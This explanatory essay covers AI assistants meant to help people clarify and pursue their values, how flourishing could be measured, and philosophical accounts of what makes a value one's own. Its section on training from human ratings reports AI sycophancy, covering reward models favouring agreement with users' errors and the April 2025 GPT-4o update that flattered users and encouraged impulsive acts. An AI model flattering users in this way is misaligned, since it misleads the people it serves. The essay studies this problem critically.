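# AI that helps people clarify and pursue their own values, and how human flourishing could be measured to assess it

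## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers propose building AI assistants that help people work out what matters to them and live by it. Most assistants are instead designed to satisfy immediate requests, and the companies that run them often want people to use them more. Completed requests and hours of use are poor evidence that anyone's life has improved, so these researchers call for measuring human flourishing, roughly how well a person's life is going as a whole, and judging AI systems by it.

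For example, a nurse named Ana might ask an assistant to help her "get healthier" while she is deciding whether to take a better-paid night job. The money would ease her worries about rent, but she would lose sleep and evenings with her family. An assistant that takes her words at face value would give her a meal plan and a daily step target. If its maker wants her to use it more, it may also add reminders and streaks. The assistant these researchers have in mind would ask why Ana wants to be healthier and whether the night job would affect that.

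### Two research programmes

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still leave people worse off, if the operator's goals conflict with what people value. They propose aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with human values at the same time. The paper has more than thirty authors, led by Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT and by Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation.

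The "stack" is the series of layers between a person and the wider economy. For example, a person may want meaningful connection, but a recommender system, the software that picks what appears in a feed, registers only clicks and comments. The company above it counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the institute's announcement of the programme, describes the same problem in healthcare, where a patient's hope of being well is reduced to billable procedures and a few biomarkers.

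To stop the loss, Edelman and colleagues propose what they call thick models of value, structured representations that record what values are about, what justifies them and how they relate, without fixing which ones people should hold. The paper lists five uses, from negotiation between AI agents to democratic regulation. The first is the value-stewardship agent, an AI agent that helps users "clarify and pursue their authentic values". In an example close to Ana's case, a user mentions "healthy living", and the agent finds out whether the user cares about vitality and joy in movement or about better test results. In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman says the agent would both help people think through their values and act on those values for them, for instance by screening tenants for a landlord who cares about more than the highest rent.

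The paper calls for measures of flourishing in its discussion of the economy. The researchers imagine an intermediary that bargains for a large group of consumers and pays a supplier according to how much the customers' lives improve, as judged by the customers' own values. In the interview, Edelman gives the example of a contract covering ten thousand chatbot users, under which the provider earns more if they learn or grow and less if they do not. Because so much money would depend on the measure, it would have to withstand manipulation. The paper calls for such a measure but does not provide one. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

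Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, arrive at a similar aim from psychology. They include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of them, Matija Franklin, also co-wrote the full-stack paper. They write that for most of the twentieth century psychologists concentrated on illness, and the instruments that diagnosed it could not show what a good life was. Positive psychology developed to fill that gap. They think AI research is now where psychology was before that. "Negative alignment", their term for work that prevents harm, sets a minimum standard but no higher aim, so a model can respect every prohibition and still flatter its users or leave them no wiser.

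Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as the development of AI systems that remain safe and cooperative and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. They say this support should be "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". Polycentric means that many bodies share oversight, and user-authored means that the person chooses the goals. One person may choose a tool that simply follows instructions, while another may authorise a system to hold them to their longer-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the relationship between user and system to that between a patient, who keeps the final say, and a doctor. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a doctor and a patient mostly agree from the outset that health is the goal, whereas Ana's assistant has to find out what she means by "health".

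They also suggest that a model with a positive aim might avoid flattery and similar faults without a separate fix for each. This remains a hypothesis for AI, because they support it by analogy with the finding that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms.

### From engagement to "time well spent"

Edelman had tried to replace an engagement metric long before chatbots. In 2008 he worked at Couchsurfing, a website through which travellers stay with local hosts. According to the Garrison Institute, the company used members' ratings to calculate the "positive hours" they had gained, then subtracted the hours they had spent making arrangements on the website. Time on the site, which many companies count as success, therefore lowered the score. The score was meant to represent hours that would never have existed without Couchsurfing. It was thus an early attempt to measure a counterfactual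 effect, the difference between what happened with an intervention and what would have happened without it. The score probably overestimated this effect, since some guests would have had a good evening anyway.

Houston, in *Peter Houston talks*, traces the phrase "time well spent" to 2013 and to Edelman and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. It was also the first name of the organisation they founded with others, now the Center for Humane Technology. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a goal for Facebook. Harris objects in Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* that advertising is the root of the problem, because it pays platforms to capture attention whatever slogan they use. Edelman came to a similar view. In his lecture *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, he calls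 the original plan naive because he had mistaken a problem of markets and institutions for a technological one. This is why the later paper addresses the whole stack.

The criticism of engagement metrics has experimental support. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged feeds to their own liking, and these feeds differed more from the engagement-maximising feed than a random feed did.

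Asking people what they want is only a partial solution. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced anger but might show people more of what they already believed. In the news study, participants' own feeds exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement feed did, so it is unclear how large that risk is.

### Training on human ratings

Chat assistants raise the problem again in a new form, because companies train them partly on people's reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from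 human judgements, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

People cannot rate every answer, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards, r:

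P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can then magnify a modest preference in the ratings for sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model would give Ana a flattering answer and a candid one equally often, and 60 per cent of raters pick the flattering one. With β at 5, the trained model flatters her 88 per cent of the time.

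Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models lean this way. They took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from larger and larger pools increased agreement with the error on those questions and increased correction on the others.

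How much human raters favor validating answers depends heavily on who they are and what researchers ask of them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices and measured how much more often people preferred the more validating answer to the less validating one. The overall margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and many of the positive margins came where agreement was right, as when the user had stated a true fact. But on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on rival answers, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Questions like Ana's, about how to live and what one owes to others, are close to the kind on which the collections differ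 most.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

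Ratings are also limited because even honest raters judge an answer when they read it, before they can see the effects of following it. Ana might give a thumbs-up to a cheerful plan for fitting exercise around night shifts, but nobody asks her to rate it again in March, when she has not slept properly for weeks.

### Preferences, values and theories of well-being

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. If Ana ranks the night post above her present job, we can't tell why from the ranking alone. Her reason could be money, dislike of a manager or pressure from a relative. Edelman and colleagues base much of their case on the fact that preferences don't reveal the reasons behind them. A value is something a person treats as worth living by, and not merely as a means to something else. Being properly awake with the people she loves might be one of Ana's values, but the higher salary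 is not if she wants it to pay the rent. Norms are shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour, such as the expectation that nurses do not treat patients when they are too tired to work safely.

Edelman offers a rough test on The Jim Rutt Show for distinguishing values from tastes and norms. People are content for others to have different tastes in ice cream, but they expect everyone to follow the norm of driving on one side of the road. A person may be glad to learn a wiser version of a value from someone else. The test assumes that some values are wiser than others, which not every philosopher would accept.

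Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Flourishing is broader. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, uses the word for a life that is going well in every respect, and he counts the person's surroundings as part of that life. An understaffed ward or a failing neighbourhood would therefore count against Ana's flourishing even if she coped well. As to what makes a life go well, Laukkonen and colleagues sort the theories into four families:

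- Hedonic theories equate well-being with pleasure, good feelings and satisfaction with life, together with freedom from suffering. By this standard Ana should take whichever post leaves her happier.
- Conative theories equate it with the satisfaction of desires, including the desires a person would have if better informed. If Ana understands what night work does to sleep and still wants the post most, taking it is good for her.
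- Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, autonomy and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Lost evenings with her family then count against the post even if Ana hardly misses them.
- Perfectionist theories locate the good life in the excellent use of human capacities and in virtues such as courage, compassion and practical wisdom. Ana would ask which post lets her become the better nurse and the better person.

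Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among the four. They treat the elements as reinforcing one another, with virtues helping people reach worthwhile goals, which bring satisfaction and happiness. Anyone who builds a measure still has to decide how much each element counts. A questionnaire about mood and one about relationships could rank Ana's two posts in opposite orders.

### Scoring a model and scoring a life

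A measure can score how a model behaves or how a person's life goes. To score a model's behaviour, testers ask it a question and grade the reply. MoReBench, one of the tests that Laukkonen and colleagues describe, uses experts' rubrics to grade the steps of a model's moral reasoning under five ethical frameworks. A tester could likewise submit Ana's request and check whether the reply mentions the night post. Such tests are quick, and a company can run them before release, but they don't measure how Ana's life goes afterwards. She might ignore an excellent reply, or have a good year despite a poor one because a better-paid day job came up.

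Measuring how well someone's life is going requires following them over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 participants returned for the second survey, though the analysis corrected statistically for the dropouts. The study also did not assign people to use or avoid the service, so those who were already becoming lonelier may have used it more.

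Random assignment deals with that difficulty. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app in which a chatbot coach recommends well-being exercises to college students. Comparing the groups lets the researchers estimate the app's effect and tell whether well-being rose or only declined less during term. Six weeks would still be short for Ana, because the harms of night work can take much longer to appear.

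Because long studies are slow and expensive, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest proxies, measures that stand in for long-term outcomes. Examples are early changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or whether someone who completes a task with an assistant's help can later do it alone. Such proxies are useful only if they predict how people fare years later, and long studies are needed first to establish whether they do.

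## What makes a value a person's own

An assistant that helps people live by their values needs some record of what those values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, accepts that people know their own lives best but denies that their choices are the last word on what they value. He grants that revealed preferences, the ones researchers infer from what people choose, are detailed, cover every part of life and reflect the trade-offs people make when something is at stake. Even people who cannot describe their values reveal preferences. If Ana knows her own life best, treating her choices as final is also politically attractive, because it stops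 anyone else from imposing "better" values on her.

### Why a record of choices falls short

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and Edelman and colleagues make overlapping cases against preferences. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. People choose out of addiction, social pressure and habit as well as from their values, and the record of choices can look the same in each case.
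2. A ranking leaves out the reasons behind it.
3. When people act from duty or a shared practice, models built on preferences tend to redescribe the act as a private benefit.
4. A system that has only preferences to go on can therefore satisfy them and still miss what the person values.

Edelman points out that companies can add to the confusion by changing the circumstances in which people choose. Someone may buy a car because they no longer have any other way to get to work, and the purchase then looks like enthusiasm for cars.

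Better statistics cannot fully separate values from the other causes of a choice. AI researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, a model in which people choose better options more often. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is how good the person expects c to be and β is how reliably they pick what they find good. This expression stays the same if both β and U change sign, so Ana's choices would look the same whether she reliably picked what she liked or what she hated. We reject the second explanation because of what we assume about people, since her choices alone don't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out this explanation.

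The missing reasons matter most when the options change. If Ana ranks her present job above the night post because she wants evenings with her family, a night post with a shorter week might suit her. If instead she dislikes driving in the dark, a night post near home would suit her better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. Thick concepts, such as health or honesty, both describe something and evaluate it.

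They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options under several thick concepts, then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides. Preferences come out of the weighing, so a record of preferences omits the evaluations and weighing that produced them. Sometimes the weighing gives no result. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, or even to call them equal. A utility function would still rank them, because it gives every option a score.

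The point about duty goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished sympathy from commitment in *Rational Fools* (1977). If Ana covers a colleague's shift because his exhaustion upsets her, she acts from sympathy, and helping makes her feel better. If she covers it because she promised to, even though she would be happier at home, she acts from commitment. An economist can still account for the second case by adding a "reward for keeping promises" to Ana's utility. Edelman and colleagues object that this misdescribes what people are doing. An audience applauds after a concert to express appreciation, and need not be doing it to get a pleasant feeling.

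This is the weakest premise when the aim is only to predict behaviour, since the added reward may predict it perfectly well. It has more force when an assistant acts on Ana's behalf and has to know that she won't trade away her promise. Sen's broader complaint, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), is that economists use a single ordering to stand for a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. Someone with no use for those distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The abstract of *Rational Fools* says he wanted to replace the single ranking with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. Ana could then rank the ordering she would like to live by above the one she acts on.

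### Can economists correct the preferences?

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If Ana wants a night job but underestimates what night work does to sleep, her true preference may be for the job she has. Harsanyi still treats her own wants as the final test of what is good for her, so correcting her mistakes does not hand the decision to someone else.

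In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) doubts that people have a set of corrected preferences to discover. In an experiment he discusses, people chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something filling and unhealthy, although their hunger at that moment had no bearing on the following week. Hunger draws attention to energy and taste, and any chooser has to divide attention somehow between those attributes and health. An economist who wanted to subtract the effect of hunger to find the true preference would therefore need to know the correct division. Dividing attention equally doesn't settle this, because health and slimness could count as one attribute or two. Calling any division correct already requires a view on what matters in a snack.

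Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that a preference ranking cannot settle what "full information" includes or which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice, so somebody has to decide. Interviewers also have to choose which preferences to ask about, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To learn whether someone values integrity, they might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, but choosing those questions already requires an understanding of integrity. Harsanyi himself relies on more than preferences when he adds up the good of a whole society. He excludes sadism, envy and malice, even when they are someone's true preferences, because he holds that morality rests on goodwill towards others.

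Information is also little help when people's wants change without their learning anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the wants people form by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings are neither better nor worse informed than their earlier ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that people partly form their preferences in conversation with a system, so satisfying those preferences cannot show whether the system respected its users or shaped what they came to want.

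These objections show that correcting preferences requires a theory of value, but not which one. Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then want. Asking Ana what she looks for in a job raises the same problem as his snack example, because she may answer differently after a night shift than on holiday.

### Slogans, charters and plain text

People could write down their values in ordinary language, including the reasons that rankings leave out. Some AI developers already train models on a "constitution", a short list of written principles. But Edelman and colleagues think that text without further structure is as indiscriminate as a ranking. In one of their examples, a student asks a system told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts,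 and each response fits the instruction. If the developers add "but be safe", they cannot foresee how the two principles will interact.

Slogans are also ambiguous. "Family Values" may express loyalty to a political side or a considered worry about child welfare. Single words in charters are hardly clearer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) shows that "honesty" can mean qualifying one's claims to match the evidence, choosing words that a listener will not misread, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Two people could therefore sign the same charter and mean different things by it.

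Edelman and colleagues argue that even if an assistant asks someone what they mean, it would still need criteria for judging whether the answer is adequate. They add that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell a user's own values from suggestions the user merely accepted.

The case against plain text is weaker than the case against rankings, because language models can often apply a vague principle sensibly in context. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that leaving the context to a model's implicit knowledge could work, but they object that nobody could then inspect the values the model was using or tell whether they were better than average. Their alternative also consists of words, but unlike a slogan, it follows a rule about what the words must describe. That rule depends on an account of what makes something a person's value.

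### Three hard cases

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a value a person's own, and three cases help to test them. A contented addict takes opioids every day, has a steady supply and is glad of it. A woman who grew up where girls did not go to school keeps house for her brother and says she never wanted anything else. A convert left bond trading to join a monastery and now finds his old ambitions empty.

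Many people would deny that the addict's craving is a value, accept the convert's new values as his own, and hesitate over whether the woman's wants are her own. Philosophers call wants like hers adaptive preferences, meaning wants that have shrunk to fit what a person can get. The hesitation is reasonable because some people do love keeping house, and an outsider who assumes that oppression explains her contentment may be insulting her.

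### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that persons differ from other creatures in having wants about their own wants. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a stronger kind of second-order desire, in which the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Course notes from Pomona College explain the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand it, but does not want to take the drug. An unwilling addict has a volition against his craving, so he can say that the force moving him is not his own.

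The contented addict resembles a figure Frankfurt calls the willing addict. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, this man would do whatever was necessary to regain his desire for the drug if a desire to abstain took over. Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug of his own free will, although his will is not free, since the craving would win whatever he thought of it. On this account the craving is his own, and so are the woman's wants if she is content to have them. The weakness, according to *It's Easy Being Free*, is that a person can bring the two levels into harmony by changing the higher want to suit the lower one, which may be what happens in adaptation. The account works better for the convert, even in the months when he still wants to trade and wishes he did not.

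There is also a problem of regress. In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson objected that if a desire needs approval from a second level, that approval seems to need approval from a third, and so on without end, as Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. It is also unclear why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. Frankfurt replied, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. That may stop the regress, but the addict and the woman can identify with their desires as decisively as anyone.

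### Strong evaluation

Watson thought that whether a person judges something worth wanting matters more than how many levels of desire stand behind it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took a related view in his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*. He distinguished weak evaluators, who ask only which option they want more, from strong evaluators, who judge the wants themselves as noble or base, deep or shallow. Klingefjord and colleagues condense this into a definition of values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for a place that is open and is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second criterion expresses something they cherish.

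This test improves on Frankfurt's account by excluding an addict who can say only that he likes the drug. An addict who calls the drug a path to insight would still pass. The woman may also pass easily, because her community has probably taught her to regard service as noble and ambition as vulgar. People learn the language of strong evaluation from others, including some who benefit from what they teach.

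Taylor's later work offers a partial remedy, which Klingefjord and colleagues adopt. A change of values counts as a gain if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. A trader who becomes a monk might say that he used to seek security in money and came to see that the fear behind this had never gone away. But a monk who becomes a trader can give an equally fluent account of what he had overlooked.

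### Attentional policies

Edelman makes Taylor's idea more concrete by asking what people look for before they choose. He gives the example of making a witty remark to colleagues. That he made the remark rather than staying silent reveals little about him. The remark was among his options because he had earlier decided to keep looking for witty things to say. He calls such a standing decision an attentional policy. It is revealing partly because attention is scarce, so someone looking for witty remarks is not looking as hard for kind ones.

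Some attentional policies are instrumental, as when a driver watches the road to avoid a crash. Others are constitutive, meaning the person considers the attention itself part of living well. Someone who has begun to be more open with friends may notice that the friendships are closer and conversation is easier, and conclude that openness is part of the kind of friendship they want. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together when making a certain kind of choice.

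Edelman suggests several questions for telling the two kinds apart:

- Do the person's reasons point to one outcome, or are they diffuse, with more benefits still to discover?
- If the stated benefits would come anyway, would the person be glad to stop paying attention?
- Would they let a clone do it for them?
- While doing it, do they keep checking whether it is working?

Ana would let a clone compare salaries, but she would not send one to have dinner with her children. Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree, though he gives no data. The clone question also has a flaw, because enjoyment is enough to pass it. Nobody would send a clone to eat their ice cream, for example. The contented addict would pass too, so whether looking for his next dose counts as one of his values depends on whether he sincerely believes it is part of living well.

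Edelman's closest example to the woman's case is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com to feed her children. Janet says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that value had guided her search, she would have considered many ways of being responsible. If she looked only for any job that paid, her choice reflects her bad situation more than a value. Edelman would then ask whether she wishes she had faced a different choice. This works for Janet because she knows what is wrong, but a woman whose hopes have adapted to her narrow options would say she wishes for no others, so the question would not reveal the problem.

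In the convert's case, attentional policies distinguish practice from doctrine. After ten years in the order, he can describe what he listens for in silence and when he speaks instead. In his first week, he may only be able to repeat the order's rule, which an interviewer would treat much like a slogan. That seems a fair description of a beginner, but it may underrate someone who is sincerely committed and has not yet formed the habits.

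### Well-being as value fulfilment

In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that a life goes well for a person to the extent that they fulfil their appropriate values over time. She takes valuing something to mean having emotions, desires and judgements about it that fit together. Values are appropriate when they suit the person's emotions, desires and judgements, and when the person can fulfil them together over a life.

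This gives a better reason to doubt the addict's contentment. He may value the drug, but he probably also values his health and his daughter, and he will lose both because of the drug. This reason depends on his own values rather than a general disapproval of drugs, so it no longer applies if he has stopped caring about anything but the drug. Tiberius can also ask whether monastic life engages the convert's feelings as well as his beliefs, and whether he can keep it up alongside whatever he still values from before.

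The woman's case remains difficult. If she feels a pang whenever her nephews leave for school, her emotions conflict with her stated judgement, and a friend could gently point this out. If she doesn't, she may be fulfilling her values completely. One could say that she would have fulfilled more with an education, but that compares her life with one in which she had different values, and the theory has no simple way to compare the two.

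None of the four accounts lets us identify complete adaptation from the person's present outlook alone. The capability approach, developed by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses instead on what a person is able to do and be, such as whether she can read or move about freely. Using it, we could count the missing school as a disadvantage without having to call her wants false. This requires a view of which abilities matter, so the approach relies partly on a standard from outside her own outlook.

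### Grammar and content

Anyone who designs a filter for "real" values can be accused of building in their own ethics. Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain the form of values but not their content, much as a grammar determines which strings of words are sentences without deciding what anyone should say. A thick model of value might, for example, require a value to be more than a means to something else, while leaving people free to live by piety, adventure or thrift. Edelman and colleagues also describe models that tie values to real practices, check that values serve some basic and uncontroversial function, or require each new value to improve on an older one in the person's own judgment.

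Some of the constraints are more neutral than others. A rule against mere means is fairly permissive, since even someone who regards building a fortune as a noble activity could satisfy it. Requiring a value to serve a function or to be an improvement gives much more discretion to whoever defines those terms. Edelman also sets aside "social visions", his term for ideas of what is right for everyone or for a group, which many religious and political people would count among their deepest values.

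Restating a rule as a value can leave out a person's reason for following it. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with a criterion that one of their interview participants arrived at, which was helping someone find people with more wisdom and life experience. The two overlap, but a believer may obey because God commands it, and advice from experienced elders captures that reason poorly. Participants did not seem to mind such reformulations. In a trial of the interview method, Moral Graph Elicitation, people whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as the rest. But the sample was American, and people can be satisfied with a summary that leaves out something they would have defended if asked.

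The reply rebuts the charge that the designers prescribe a single way to live, but it doesn't make their approach neutral. Preference-based methods aren't neutral either, since somebody has to choose their questions and corrections. The woman's case also shows a drawback of keeping the content thin. An assistant that follows the grammar strictly would help her run the house well but have no reason to mention that the adult literacy class has a free place. For it to have a reason, its designers would have to decide that being able to read matters, whether or not she has ever asked for it.

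## Whether clarifying a value discovers it or changes it

Suppose someone tells the woman who keeps house for her brother about the free place in the literacy class. A year later she can read, and she says she had always wanted to. The class may have helped her notice a value she already held, or it may have given her a new one that she now believes she always had. The same doubt arises whenever an AI assistant helps someone clarify what they care about.

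On the discovery view, a person's values already exist and reflection uncovers them, so an account of Ana's values can be accurate or inaccurate. On the formation view, putting a value into words partly forms it, so an assistant that helps Ana find the words also influences what she comes to value.

### What a better-informed self would advise

The philosopher Peter Railton gave the discovery view one of its best-known forms. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body, character and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for Lonnie, whatever he craves. Philosophers call this an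 ideal-advisor theory, because it equates a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want for their actual self.

The last phrase separates Railton from Harsanyi, whose "true preferences" are what the informed person would want. A fully informed Ana would not want to read about shift work and sleep, because she would already know all about it, but she would want the actual Ana to read about it.

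Three philosophers doubt that the advisor could do the job. David Velleman, criticising a similar theory by Richard Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), pointed out that the same fact affects people differently depending on how it is presented. Ana could learn about the health risks of night work from a table of figures or from a film about one exhausted nurse. Both might be accurate yet leave her wanting different things, and the standard of "full and vivid information" does not specify which to show her.

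David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) objects that the advisor could compare two lives fairly only by knowing what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person unaware of what the wider society offers. An advisor who remembers a dozen other lives cannot experience that life as the Amish person does. If the advisor samples lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Wiping her memory between lives and restoring it at the end only postpones the problem, because she must then judge all of them from a single point of view.

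Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that anyone able to appreciate so many lives would need capacities and traits that the actual person lacks. The fully informed Ana might in effect be a different person, and it is unclear why Ana should take her word.

These objections matter little in Lonnie's case, where a single fact settles the matter and almost any way of telling him would do. A modest version of the theory, limited to what Ana would want if she knew a few relevant facts, is therefore still useful. But it no longer guarantees one right answer, because what she ends up wanting can depend on which facts she learns and in what order.

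Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same idea to humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is for box B.

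The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. It would also have to allow for what Yudkowsky calls spread, meaning uncertainty about what someone would want, and muddle, meaning conflict within one person's wishes. Harder cases are less like Fred's, since growing up together and becoming better people are changes of character that could go several ways. Velleman's difficulty also applies here, because somebody has to decide how the imagined people learn and mature. Yudkowsky would extrapolate in the way people themselves would wish, but that helps only if their wishes about how to extrapolate also converge.

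### How describing a value can change it

Charles Taylor, whose account of strong evaluation appeared in the previous section, also supplies the central argument for the formation view. He describes a man who sees his struggle with his weight as a matter of dignity. Once someone persuades him that it is only a question of getting more satisfaction overall, he stops feeling degraded when he overeats and feels only that he has made a bad trade. The new description has changed his experience. Similarly, Ana will probably feel guilty about refusing the night post if she describes it as selfish, but she may feel resolute if she describes it as protecting her evenings with the children.

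Taylor thinks that Ana has an inarticulate sense of what matters before she speaks, and that a description can be faithful to it or distort it. He therefore doesn't think people can make themselves value whatever they like by choosing their words. This makes his position weaker, and more plausible, than the claim that we invent our values.

On Ruth Chang's account, people can form values when they make hard choices. *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. If Ana's two jobs were exactly equal, a small pay rise would make the night post better. In a hard choice, a small rise doesn't settle which job is better. Chang holds in later work, including *Hard Choices* (2017), that when reasons don't settle a choice in this way, people can commit themselves to an option and so create a new reason for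 it. A defender of discovery can reply that one job is better for Ana and she doesn't know which. The philosopher John Broome argues instead that the word "better" is too vague to settle such comparisons. The pay-rise test does not decide between these explanations, since Ana would also remain uncertain after a small rise if she just didn't know which job was better.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change the people who make them. Her example is becoming a parent, which she says teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about most. She concludes that they can't decide by imagining how parenthood would suit them, because they haven't experienced it and their preferences may change. Critics answer that people can rely on what parents report. Paul replies that deciding on those reports alone means setting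 aside one's own perspective on a very personal question. She suggests that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. Ana has worked occasional nights, so the post would be a smaller change for her than parenthood, but two years of it could still change how much she minds missing dinner.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard asks how anyone can change their values deliberately, since a value that follows from their old ones isn't really new, and adopting one that doesn't seems arbitrary. Her answer is that people can be aspirants, who act on a value they only partly grasp and are trying to acquire. For example, a student in a music appreciation class may need to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony, while hoping that the music will eventually be enough to hold her attention. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic" because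 she acts in anticipation of an understanding she does not yet have.

This gives a fairer account of the monk in his first week than a search for established habits of attention does. It may also describe the woman in the literacy class. If she went with a vague sense that being able to read would be worthwhile, "I always wanted to read" exaggerates something true. Railton could say that her ideal advisor would have told her to go. But an advisor who values reading might give different advice from one who shares her original outlook, and his theory doesn't specify which advisor has authority.

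### Preferences that depend on the question

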